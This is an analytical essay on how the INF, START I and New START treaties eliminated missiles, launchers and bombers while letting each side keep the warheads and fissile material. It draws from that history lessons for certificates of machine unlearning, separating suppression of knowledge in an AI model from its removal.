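# Eliminating nuclear delivery vehicles while keeping the warheads, and what it implies for certificates of machine unlearning

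## What the treaties destroyed, what they left, and what an unlearning certificate claims

From 1987 onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to cut their nuclear delivery vehicles and launchers and to let each other check the cuts. Delivery vehicles are the missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons to their targets, and launchers are the silos, vehicles and submarine tubes that fire the missiles. None of these agreements required either side to destroy warheads or the plutonium and highly enriched uranium inside them. A government could remove and store a missile's warhead, burn the missile in front of foreign inspectors, and receive a signed record of the burning.

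AI developers face a comparable problem with machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. A regulator or auditor may ask for a certificate that the unlearning worked. The developer may be able to show that the model no longer answers questions on the subject, even though the knowledge is still in the model. The arms treaties are a useful precedent because their drafters had to write down, item by item, what counted as eliminated and what an official could honestly sign.

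### The parts of a nuclear weapon system

The delivery vehicle gives a weapon its range and most of its accuracy. Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the Soviet SS-20, a missile that could hit targets throughout Europe, with a range of about 5,000 kilometres and an estimated accuracy of 300 metres. Its rocket stages gave it that range, and its accuracy came from guidance equipment that engineers could remove and keep.

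The launcher holds the missile until a crew fires it. The SS-20's launcher was a vehicle that crews could move from place to place, with a mechanism that raised the missile upright. A missile without a launcher can be stored for years but is of little use in a war.

The front section of a long-range ballistic missile contains one or more reentry vehicles, the shells that protect the warheads from heat as they fall back through the atmosphere. The SS-20 carried three, and its crew could aim each at a separate target. Each shell holds a warhead, which is the nuclear explosive device. The warhead contains fissile material, plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Technicians who take a warhead apart still have the fissile material.

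The system needs all of these parts at once, so losing any one of them disables it for a time. How long it stays disabled depends on which part is missing and what the owner has kept.

### Three treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It required each side to eliminate all its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, within three years of the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988, and banned both sides from building new ones (Reagan Library, 1987). *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report from the US On-Site Inspection Agency, lists 2,692 eliminated missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The Soviet total included 718 SS-12s and 654 SS-20s, and the American total included 443 cruise missiles and 234 Pershing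 IIs. Missiles were fewer than half of the items eliminated. International Information Programs, an American government information service, puts the full count at 2,332 items for the United States and 5,439 for the Soviet Union, including 289 American and 825 Soviet launchers. From July 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*), and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026).

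START I, which George Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, covered strategic weapons, the longest-range class: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It mostly set ceilings but also banned a few kinds of weapon, including mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs and systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The text of the START I treaty (1991) gave each side seven years from entry into force to get down to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The two governments assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile in an agreed database, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, so nobody had to count the actual warheads. American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, up to 150 bombers. A bomber that carried only other nuclear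 weapons counted as one, however many bombs it could hold.

The treaty allowed 154 deployed heavy ICBMs with 1,540 warheads attributed to them, or ten each. Under this rule, a state that eliminated the silo of one such missile lowered its warhead total by ten, even if it put all ten warheads into storage.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* set three ceilings: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Its count was closer to the real number of warheads than START I's. The 2017 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the 1,550 covered the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber.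 A side could therefore lower its total by removing warheads from missiles and storing them, without destroying anything. A later edition dates the treaty's five-year extension to 3 February 2021. From 2023 Russia stopped taking part in parts of the verification regime. In February 2026, days after the treaty expired, Russian officials said that Russia would stay within its central limits as long as the United States did.

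The table sets out how the three agreements treated each part of the system.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Every ground-launched missile with a range of 500–5,500 km, with its stages and launcher; also specified canisters, transporters and shelters, and the front sections of deployed missiles | Enough to get under the ceilings: ICBMs for mobile launchers and their canisters, mobile launchers, silos, submarine launch tubes, heavy bombers | Enough to get under the ceilings, by less demanding procedures than START I's |
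| Convert | Missile bases, for ground-launched missiles outside the treaty | Heavy bombers, to other roles; launchers, to fire a different type of missile | Strategic arms that a side chose to convert instead of eliminating |
| Only count or cap | Warheads, at an agreed number per missile type, for the interim ceilings | Warheads, at an agreed number per type of missile or bomber; spare ICBMs for mobile launchers (250 at most) | Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one per deployed bomber |
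| Leave alone | Warhead devices, their fissile material, guidance elements; air- and sea-launched missiles | Reentry vehicles taken off missiles, with the weapons inside; the total number of spare silo-based ICBMs and SLBMs | Stored warheads, their fissile material, shorter-range nuclear weapons |

The INF Treaty and START I differed in a way the bottom row doesn't show. The INF *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (the Elimination Protocol) required crews to crush or flatten the SS-20's front section with its reentry vehicles, but not the "nuclear warhead devices", so the shell was destroyed and the explosive was kept. START I defined a reentry vehicle to include any weapon inside it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, an American commentary on the START I procedures, nothing in that treaty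 restricted what the owner did with reentry vehicles after removing them from missiles. The owner could therefore store the shell and explosive together. Both governments could call the missile eliminated under either treaty, although START I let the owner keep more of it.

### Which missiles START I destroyed

Under START I, inspectors watched the destruction of surplus ICBMs for mobile launchers, which travel by road or rail. Summaries of the treaty often give the impression that this was true of all surplus missiles. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991), or Conversion or Elimination Protocol, sets out the full procedure for the mobile missiles. The owner first removed the reentry vehicles. Inspectors then confirmed the type and number of the missiles and read a unique identifier on each. Crews blew up or burned any stages that still contained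 solid fuel, and they crushed, cut up or blew up the motor cases, the nozzles and what remained of the front section.

For silos and submarines, the owner had to eliminate the launcher. Before work began on a silo, the owner moved the missile and all support equipment at least 1,000 metres away. Crews then removed or destroyed the door and wrecked the silo, either by digging to a depth of at least eight metres or by blasting to at least six. They had 180 days to finish, and the hole had to stay open to view for another 90. The other side had no right to inspect any of this, so it relied on 30 days' notice and on national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors). The procedure for submarines was similar. The owner unloaded the missiles, then cut out either the whole missile section or the launch tubes and the hull around them, and could afterwards refit the boat for other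 work.

According to the article-by-article analysis, eliminating a launcher created no duty to eliminate the missile removed from it, and the owner could either destroy the missile or reclassify it as "non-deployed". The treaty text supports this. Article IV capped spare ICBMs for mobile launchers at 250 but set no overall cap on spare silo-based ICBMs or SLBMs. It allowed a silo base only two or four spares of each type, depending on how much loading equipment the base had, and required the rest to stay at declared sites such as storage and repair facilities. Article V also banned systems for rapid reload, and using the retained missiles again would have required launchers that counted against the limits. The missiles were still intact, however, and a count of destroyed silos does not show how many were kept.

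A bomber could legally count as eliminated up to 60 days before it was fully destroyed. Crews cut off the tail, then separated the wings and cut the fuselage in two. The aircraft stopped counting against the limits as soon as the tail was off, and the owner then had 60 days to finish. According to the analysis, the deadline was meant to prevent a build-up of aircraft that no longer counted but had not been fully destroyed.

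Road-mobile launchers show why drafters became so particular about cuts. Under the INF Treaty, crews cut a piece off the rear of each SS-23 launcher, but according to the analysis, the Soviets later welded sections back onto some of them. START I still required a cut, of at least 0.78 metres, and also banned attaching anything that would lengthen the chassis again.

### What the inspectors signed

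Immediately before one side began an INF elimination, an inspector from the other side confirmed and recorded the type and number of the items, and could insist on looking inside a launch canister. If crews burned a missile stage, an inspector watched continuously until the burning ended. Under Section II, paragraph 8 of the Elimination Protocol, a representative of the side that owned the missiles and the leader of the other side's inspection team then confirmed in writing the type and number of items and that the elimination procedures had been completed.

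That statement is strong, because two adversaries signed it and one of them had watched the elimination, but it covers a narrow matter. Its meaning depends on the list of procedures behind it. For a Pershing II, the American ballistic missile, the list required crews to crush or flatten the front section "minus nuclear warhead device and guidance elements". The confirmation was accurate and complete even with the warhead safe in an American bunker, because it did not cover the warhead.

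Under Section I, paragraph 6 of START I's Conversion or Elimination Protocol, the inspection team leader and a member of the host's escort signed a "factual written report" of what the team had observed. Their signatures confirmed that the team had completed its inspection, whereas signatures under the INF Treaty confirmed that the elimination procedures were complete. The START I report set out the team's observations so that other people could draw that conclusion themselves.

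Officials in the two capitals judged compliance. According to the article-by-article analysis, the inspecting side made its official judgment on whether the other side had met its obligations only after officials at home had studied the inspection report. Richter describes the same division of labour under the INF Treaty, where neither inspectors nor escorts were entitled to evaluate compliance. An INF team leader could confirm that a given number of SS-20s had gone through the required procedures, but governments decided whether the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty, drawing also on satellite data and other inspection reports. This restriction seems sensible, because a team at one elimination site had no way of knowing about missiles somewhere else.

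Some eliminations produced no joint signature. Verification of a START I silo's destruction relied on the owner's notification and the other side's satellites. Once the owner had emptied an INF missile base and given notice, the base counted as eliminated either after an inspection or 60 days after the scheduled date. A database could therefore use "eliminated" both for a process that a rival had watched from start to finish and for a base whose deadline had passed without an inspection.

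### Unlearning, suppression and removal

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and stores what it learns in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning changes those weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned certain material. A person can get a capability out of a model by several access routes, such as asking a direct question, putting documents in the prompt, or fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new text. The difficulty is that a model may behave as if ignorant along one route and still show the knowledge along another.

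Suppression is unlearning that blocks one or more access routes while the knowledge stays in the weights. Removal is unlearning that leaves the model no easier to retrain on the knowledge than a model that never had it.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' letters, and one patient asks the hospital to delete her data. The developer adjusts the weights until the model answers every question about her by denying any knowledge of her. An auditor then runs a relearning test, briefly retraining the model and measuring how much of the lost information comes back. The retraining text contains only her name and address. If the model now produces her diagnosis, and a model never trained on her letters does not after the same retraining, then the diagnosis was still in the weights, and the developer had suppressed it rather than removed it. Removal would have left the model no better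 at producing the diagnosis than the one never trained on her letters, whatever retraining text the auditor used.

In an unlearning certificate, a developer states to a regulator or auditor that it has unlearned specified data or knowledge, and gives the evidence. (Researchers also use a stricter, mathematical definition of certified removal.) Both the developer who suppressed the diagnosis and the developer who removed it could write "unlearned" on such a certificate, since the model's answers to direct questions would look the same. The missile treaties defined "eliminated" with a list of cuts, burns and depths, so a reader could check what the list left out. An unlearning certificate also needs to list which access routes were tested and which were not.

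The comparison is limited because a warhead is a separate object, and inspectors at an elimination site could see that a front section had arrived without one. In a model, the knowledge and the routes to it are in the same set of numbers, so nobody can lift the knowledge out as they would a warhead. It may therefore be harder for the issuer of an unlearning certificate to know which has been removed and which remains. In both fields, the reader must work out what a certificate shows about the capability when every statement on it is true but concerns only one component.

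## Choosing what to eliminate: why negotiators picked missiles and not warheads

When Gorbachev agreed on 22 July 1987 to eliminate every missile in the INF Treaty's range, the Soviet government attached several conditions, including that both sides also eliminate the warheads. The Americans refused. The staff of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave their account of the dispute in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*, a history of the talks for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Staples (1988) circulated. They wrote that the United States had wanted to concentrate on missiles and their delivery systems "for a variety of reasons", but the only reason they named was the difficulty of verifying the destruction of warheads.

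In mid-September the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the owner would keep the warhead device and guidance equipment and destroy the rest of the front section. Soviet negotiators soon reopened the question and did not drop it until a meeting in Moscow on 22 and 23 October. The compromise went into the treaty.

The agency's staff believed that the Soviets' real target was West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. According to the US Department of Defense, West Germany owned 72 of them and the United States owned their warheads. The Americans refused to negotiate about an ally's missiles, but a rule requiring them to destroy their own warheads would have disarmed those missiles anyway. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had scrapped theirs, and the United States agreed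 to treat the West German missiles' reentry vehicles like any other front section. This is the American account, prepared for senators about to vote on the treaty, and the Soviets may have had other motives.

### The reasons American officials gave

President Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate on 25 January 1988 with a detailed legal commentary. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) gives three reasons for sparing the warheads. Destroying them would be "meaningless" unless the treaty also banned making new ones, such a ban would be extremely hard to verify because warheads are small, and the United States needed the fissile material. In the hearings that followed, officials added that inspections would expose secret technology, that destroying nuclear material raised safety concerns, and that the treaty was about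 a class of missiles.

Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who was working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify warhead destruction, accepted the point about manufacture. On the day of the signing, he told the Los Angeles Times (*The Washington Summit*) that destroying warheads made no sense "unless you clamp shut the spigot" of new nuclear material. But he wanted both governments to cut off that supply, and he called the treaty's lack of warhead provisions "a definite omission".

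The objection applies to missiles too, since burning several hundred SS-20s would have achieved little if a factory could replace them. The negotiators therefore banned producing and flight-testing new ones. They could have proposed a similar ban for warheads, but it would have had to cover far more than the INF missiles, because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons that the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration was planning a larger arsenal and had rejected a halt to the production of nuclear material. The possibility of making new warheads therefore explains why destroying INF warheads alone would have achieved little. It doesn't show that a wider agreement was impossible, because that depended on whether anyone could verify it.

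The negotiators wrote the INF counting rules around what a satellite could see. Crews stored the Pershing II in separate stages, so the longest stage counted as a complete missile. Soviet crews kept the SS-20 in a launch canister, so each canister counted as a missile unless the Soviets could prove that it held none. An American analyst who found a canister in a photograph could therefore count one missile without knowing what was inside. For a cruise missile, which has wings like an aircraft, the airframe counted as the missile.

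The treaty also made some missiles easier to photograph by satellite. The first stage of the SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviets could keep. To show that they were not hiding SS-20s at SS-25 bases, the Soviets had to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles outside on request, up to six times a year. American inspectors also watched the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, where workers had assembled both types. A warhead, by contrast, fits inside a missile's front section, and no satellite could pick one out inside a bunker.

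Even so, the missiles were hard to count. The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought there were about 1,000, according to sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. The CIA's estimates were closer to the Soviet figure. Satellites were much better at finding bases and launchers than missiles that had never left a warehouse.

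Officials relied on the flight-test ban to deal with hidden missiles. Edward Rowny, an arms control adviser to the administration, told the Senate committee that the Soviets could not trust the safety and reliability of untested missiles for more than a few years. Paul Nitze, another presidential adviser, conceded that they could hide some INF missiles. He argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly, risky and less reliable each year (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). The treaty put no similar pressure on anyone who stored a warhead. This difference is probably the best technical argument for choosing missiles, because it holds even if some missiles go uncounted.

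**Secrecy.** According to Time, administration officials said the United States had insisted on keeping the warheads partly to shield sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors. The Soviets would also have had any inspection right the Americans demanded. The United States had proposed inspections of any suspicious site in either country when both sides still expected to keep some INF missiles. After Gorbachev accepted a total ban, it weighed the benefits of such inspections against letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive American facilities, and dropped the proposal. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American team at the INF talks, told senators he was happy to say the United States had some secrets (*No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*, Los Angeles Times).

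Secrecy also hampered the scientists working with von Hippel. Jeremy Stone, their project's American administrator, said that both sides' secrecy about weapon designs had slowed their work on destroying warheads. Secrecy is a good explanation for the choice of missiles, because it applied to both governments regardless of their good faith, and later projects to inspect warheads had to find ways around it. But it doesn't explain why each side should keep its nuclear material. Each could have dismantled its warheads in private and handed over the plutonium and uranium for disposal, although the other side would not have known how many warheads the material came from.

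The shortage of fissile material was real in one sense. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on signing day that the United States had produced no new uranium for weapons since 1964 and had cut plutonium production sharply since the 1970s. It had maintained its stockpile partly by recycling material from old warheads. Farenthold (1988) noted in *A Breakthrough in Arms Control* that the administration was still citing the shortage when crews destroyed the first two Pershings in Texas in September 1988.

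Robert Alvarez of the Environmental Policy Institute expected a surplus instead. If the INF Treaty led to a 50% cut in long-range weapons, he said, the Pentagon would be "awash in plutonium". The administration expected a shortage because it assumed it would need material for more weapons, while Alvarez was considering what would happen if the arsenal were halved.

The shortage is also hard to reconcile with the argument about manufacture. If each side could make new material, the United States had little need to save the old, and if material was scarce, destroying it would have limited what the United States could build. Both arguments can hold only if scarcity limited one side more than the other. The administration did believe that the Soviets could outproduce the United States, so it could expect equal destruction to hurt the Americans more. That was an understandable reason to keep its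 warheads, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone could verify their destruction.

**Safety.** Officials said less about safety, at least in the press accounts. The danger of burning or blowing up a missile with plutonium on board is a good reason to remove the warhead first, but a weaker reason to keep it for good. Experts quoted on signing day thought the uranium and plutonium could be used in reactors or put into glass and buried. But earlier administrations had barred weapons-grade plutonium from commercial power plants because they feared theft by terrorists, and burial raised environmental concerns.

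The decision to write a treaty about missiles dates from 1981. Gottemoeller recounts in *Looking Back* (2007) that Reagan asked for a proposal that would fit in one sentence and sound like real disarmament. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested that the United States cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Perle thought the Soviets would never accept. His proposal did not mention warheads, and six years later it became the basis of the treaty.

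Banning the whole class made verification easier. While the plan was for each side to keep missiles carrying 100 warheads, the negotiators could not ban production or flight tests. Under a total ban, any missile found after the deadline was a violation, so nobody had to check whether it put a side over its limit.

Saying that the treaty left out warheads because it was about missiles is somewhat circular. A better argument is that the SS-20 alarmed NATO because NATO had no missile of similar range and accuracy with which to answer it, and a warhead in storage did not pose that threat. This argument works as long as the warhead's owner has no other missile that can do the same job, but the treaty's main critic in the Senate said that the Soviets had one.

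### The Senate hearings of January 1988

Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the treaty. On 26 January he told the American negotiators, "The missile is the carrying case, and the warhead goes boom and kills you." He argued that the Soviets could take the warheads off their SS-20s and put them on other missiles, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senators Call Helms’ INF Criticism a ‘Red Herring’*.

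Glitman replied that it was very hard to pick up a nuclear device and throw it at somebody, so the warhead had to have a missile. That answers a claim that a warhead is dangerous by itself, but not Helms's point about other missiles. The Soviets still had plenty of those, including intercontinental missiles, which the INF Treaty did not cover.

Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, said that mounting old warheads on new missiles was conceivable but hardly practical, and that people do not put 1935 engines into 1988 Cadillacs. Two days later, Nitze said he did not know whether the Soviets could do it, but he pointed out that their medium-range and long-range missiles were very different systems. Neither man offered an engineering analysis, so their remarks cast doubt on Helms's claim but did not refute it.

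Reusing the fissile material is easier than reusing a whole warhead, and the United States was already doing it. Helms also complained that the treaty spared this material. Max Kampelman, the chief American arms negotiator, and Glitman answered that no agreement between the two countries banned the production of new nuclear material, so saving the old material mattered little. This answer was fairly strong for the Soviet Union, because a government with working production plants does not need material from SS-20 warheads. It was less convincing for the United States, whose officials wanted the old material because they were short of it.

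Glitman went further and said the treaty provided for making the warhead inoperable, with only the fissile material saved. But according to the White House's commentary, the owner could keep the complete warhead device. Glitman may have used "warhead" to mean the whole front section, since crews did crush what was left of it. If so, a senator who took him literally would have believed the treaty destroyed more than it did.

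Helms also argued that, without moving any warheads, the Soviets could aim their SS-25s at the European cities that the SS-20s had covered. Nitze agreed that the treaty allowed this, but said that using expensive long-range missiles for a medium-range job was generally "a waste of assets". He conceded that the Soviets could do it and disputed only whether they would find it worthwhile.

Most of the committee lost patience with Helms. Joseph Biden, a Democrat from Delaware, called the warhead argument a red herring, and Daniel Evans, a Republican from Washington, called it "a crimson whale". Alan Cranston of California warned that the inspections Helms wanted would give Soviet officials free access to the nuclear reactors in Helms's own state. This was a campaign jibe, but it raised a serious point about reciprocity, because a treaty covering fissile material would require the United States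 to accept foreign inspectors wherever it handled that material.

Helms and his allies tried ten times to change the treaty's text, but no attempt won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, the paper reported in *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Helms was right that the treaty would not destroy the explosive part of a single weapon, and his opponents did not really dispute that. They thought getting rid of the missiles was worth doing anyway. The committee's own report called the treaty "admittedly a modest success in military terms", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Today Will Urge Senate OK of INF Treaty*.

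### Cruise missiles with conventional warheads

Perle, who had by then left the Pentagon, attacked the treaty for destroying too much. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) explains that it banned ground-launched missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. Perle told senators that the ban on conventional cruise missiles was the treaty's most serious defect, because it deprived American commanders of an accurate, long-range conventional weapon. He wanted the Senate to amend the text.

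Officials told the Los Angeles Times that his change would create a "verification nightmare" (*Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*). Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles could look the same from outside, so inspectors would have needed very intrusive access to military sites and the missiles themselves to tell them apart. One official said that "nobody was wild about the Soviets peeking" into how American cruise missiles were built and wired.

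The negotiators avoided the problem by making the type of warhead irrelevant. If either side had ever tested or deployed one missile of a given type to deliver a weapon, even in a test with a dummy warhead, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier. An inspector could therefore identify a banned missile by its type, without checking what it carried.

The negotiators left warheads out of the treaty, despite the danger they posed, because they were hard to inspect. This was the issue in the dispute with Helms. The dispute with Perle was about conventional weapons that nobody had originally been worried about, which the negotiators included because of the same difficulty. Both choices set limits that inspectors could verify, but the second meant that the United States gave up a conventional weapon that some of its own officials wanted.

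The line also left a large gap, because both countries could keep cruise missiles of similar range on ships, submarines and aircraft. A missile launched from the sea might still reach a target that was safe from truck-launched missiles.

### Counting warheads without looking at them

The negotiators still needed some warhead numbers, because an SS-20 carried three warheads and a Pershing II carried one. Before the total ban took effect, the INF Treaty limited each side to deployed missiles carrying 180 warheads. The limit used an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, so the Soviets could have met it with 60 deployed SS-20s and no other type.

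START I's ceiling worked the same way. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) summarises it as 6,000 warheads "attributed to" 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles. Because warheads were attributed, a country's total stayed the same even if some of its missiles carried fewer warheads than their assigned number or it had another 3,000 warheads in a bunker.

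The figure is therefore an estimate of how many warheads a country could launch with the missiles it has ready. That is a sensible measure for someone worried about a sudden attack, because a warhead in a bunker cannot be used until a crew fits it to a delivery vehicle. The other side can also check the figure by counting missiles, though it is a poor guide to how many warheads the country owns.

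The estimate was poor for the bombers that counted as a single warhead, because the official total could be well below what they could deliver. New START switched to counting the warheads actually on missiles, but this total could also be below capacity. According to the Senate committee, American ICBMs could still carry more warheads than they had on board. The committee saw this as an advantage, since the United States could add warheads from storage if one type failed or relations with Russia collapsed.

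People who quote these figures often drop the qualification. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote in 1988 that the INF Treaty would abolish about 3% of the superpowers' nuclear arsenals. That may fairly describe the weapons the two sides took out of service, but the treaty did not reduce the number of warheads they owned.

### When the visible item is the one that matters

Negotiators chose items that the other side could see, count and inspect without learning anything secret. Missiles, canisters, silos and airframes roughly qualified, but warheads did not. Someone writing an unlearning certificate will usually face the same pressure, because nobody can certify the destruction of something the owner will not show. Choosing the item that is easiest to verify is reasonable, but the capability may depend on something else.

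Destroying an item removes a capability when the owner cannot use the capability without that item, cannot replace it quickly or in secret, and has no permitted substitute. The Americans applied something like this test in 1983. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to "liquidate" surplus missiles in Europe, but American officials worked out that the Soviets would destroy only one missile for each surplus launcher and could keep stockpiling new ones. They rejected the offer because the Soviets could have deployed those stockpiled missiles later.

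The INF missiles passed most of this test. A warhead was useless without a missile, and the bans on production and flight-testing made it hard to rebuild the old force unnoticed. The treaty was weakest on substitutes, as Helms had noticed, because SS-25s and sea-launched cruise missiles remained legal. The Soviet Union could still hit the SS-20's targets with other weapons, whereas a country with no other nuclear missile would have lost its entire missile force, even if it kept every warhead.

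## Taking the warhead off and following where it went

The United States deployed 120 Pershing II missiles at three bases in West Germany, starting in 1983. Each carried one W85 warhead with a variable yield of 0.3 to 80 kilotons. By May 1991 the United States had withdrawn and destroyed all of these missiles, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*, a page from a 1998 study of American nuclear spending, but it kept the W85s.

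### One Pershing II, from base to scrap

Under Section II, paragraph 3 of the INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, the owner "may" remove the nuclear warhead device and guidance elements before the missile arrives at the elimination facility. American technicians could therefore remove the warhead at a base or depot of their choice, before any Soviet inspector at the elimination site saw it or the missile. The paragraph gives inspectors no right to watch the removal, and it does not require the owner to record how many warheads it removed or where they went.

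The missile could then reach the facility with an empty front section. This didn't change the Soviet inspector's count, which covered missiles and not warheads, or the record both sides signed after crews had destroyed the stages and crushed the front section.

The verified record of the warhead ends when technicians lift it out of the front section. The Soviet team leader could confirm that crews had crushed the shell, because his team had watched them do it, but he could not know whether the warhead was still in Germany, in an American bunker or already inside another weapon. The only accounts of what happened next come from the American government and outside researchers, and no Soviet official countersigned them.

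Counting crushed front sections doesn't give the number of warheads either. The protocol required crews to eliminate front sections only for deployed missiles, and its procedure for the Soviet SS-5 has no step for a front section. Missiles could also outnumber warheads. The United States eliminated 234 Pershing IIs, but the usual figure for W85 warhead production is 215.

### What the rules against restoration covered

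Section II of the Elimination Protocol begins by requiring procedures that let both sides reliably determine the type and number of items and that "preclude the possibility of restoration of such items" for purposes the treaty did not allow.

The drafters took care to prevent missiles and launchers from being restored. Crews had to make many of the cuts away from assembly joints, so that they could not simply bolt the halves back together. A stage could not carry measuring instruments while it burned, and an inspector checked for them beforehand. A side could also destroy a missile by launching it, but could collect only the flight data it needed for range safety. These data restrictions presumably stopped the owner from using an elimination as a rocket test. A side had 48 hours to notify the other if it lost a listed item or an accident destroyed one.

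These rules did not apply to the warhead device. "Such items" refers to a list of missiles, stages, front sections, canisters, launchers and supporting equipment, but not warheads. The device appears in the elimination procedures only as a part to be removed. If the Americans had lost a Pershing launcher, they would have had to tell Moscow within two days, but the rule did not cover the loss of a W85 warhead.

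One clause did follow reentry vehicles after they had left their missiles. Paragraph 9 covers reentry vehicles "released from existing programs of cooperation", meaning the American ones on West Germany's Pershing IAs. The United States had to bring them home and eliminate them in the last fifteen days of the elimination period, after all the treaty's missiles were gone. Although these weapons were politically sensitive, the United States had to use the same procedures as for every other front section, so it crushed the shells and could keep the warhead devices.

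Reusing a warhead therefore did not break the rule against restoration. A W85 inside a bomb is not a restored Pershing II, and the INF Treaty did not limit bombs. Putting a W85 on a new ground-launched missile of the banned range would have violated the treaty only because the missile itself was banned.

### The same gap in START I

START I required the owner of a mobile ICBM to take the warheads off before inspectors arrived to confirm what the missile was. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* states that the owner "shall remove the missile's reentry vehicle or vehicles". The owner could also remove the guidance equipment and the penetration aids (decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past missile defences). During the elimination, crews crushed, cut or blew up the platform that had held the reentry vehicles.

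The drafters probably made removal compulsory for secrecy, since it kept foreign inspectors away from the reentry vehicles, and for safety, since it kept plutonium away from explosives and burning fuel. Removal also meant that inspectors at an elimination never saw the missile's warheads, even from outside. The INF rule had at least allowed a missile to arrive with its warhead on board.

The protocol's procedure for mobile missiles included no further step for the reentry vehicles after their removal. The missile stopped counting against the treaty's limits once crews had destroyed it, and the owner could keep what it had removed. For a missile in a silo, the owner only had to move the missile away and did not have to remove the reentry vehicles.

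START I produced a better record of the missiles than the INF Treaty did, because inspectors read each missile's unique identifier, but its record of the warheads was no better. The inspection report showed exactly which missile the crews had destroyed, but not where its warheads were.

### The W85 becomes a bomb

The United States completed the first W85 warhead in February 1983 and the last in July 1986. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had adapted it from the B61, a nuclear bomb in production since the 1960s. The W85 reportedly used the same pit, the plutonium core of the weapon's first stage, as one version of the B61.

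After the treaty, engineers put the W85 back into a bomb, the B61-10. They began developing it in April 1989, and plants completed the first one in May 1990 and the last in September 1991. So American workers were building Pershing II warheads into new bombs while crews were still destroying the missiles under the treaty. This did not violate the treaty. Brookings notes that the treaty did not require the United States to destroy the W85s, and that the country sent them back to Europe as bombs.

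The Soviet Union still gained from the treaty, which removed a particularly threatening way of delivering the W85. A Pershing II could reach its target from a launcher in West Germany, whereas a B61 needs an aircraft to carry it, which air defences may shoot down. But the treaty did not reduce the number of nuclear explosives available for use in Europe, at least for this warhead.

The B61-10 was still in the American stockpile in 2014, according to Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists. The Obama administration proposed retiring it, along with several other versions, once the new B61-12 bomb was ready. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B61 Thermonuclear Bomb* describes the B61-12 programme as having "consolidated" four older versions, including the B61-10.

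That word doesn't necessarily mean that the old W85s are now inside the new bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) explain in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the B61-12 uses a modified version of the nuclear explosive from a different bomb, the B61-4, so it probably replaced the B61-10 without reusing its explosive. These accounts do not establish where the former W85s are now or whether they are still intact.

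### The W84 goes into storage

The United States completed the first W84, the warhead for its ground-launched cruise missile, in June 1983 and finished production in September 1988, nine months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty banning the missile. In an October 2010 article, Kristensen wrote that the W84 was redundant before production ended and remained in military warehouses from then on. The government formally retired it in 2006–2007.

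Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W-84 Warhead* (2001) lists the W84s in storage as inactive, meaning they lacked tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion. Without it, a W84 could produce only its lowest yield of 0.2 kilotons, compared with a maximum of 150. The owner could have restored the full yield by putting tritium back, since the rest of the warhead was still there.

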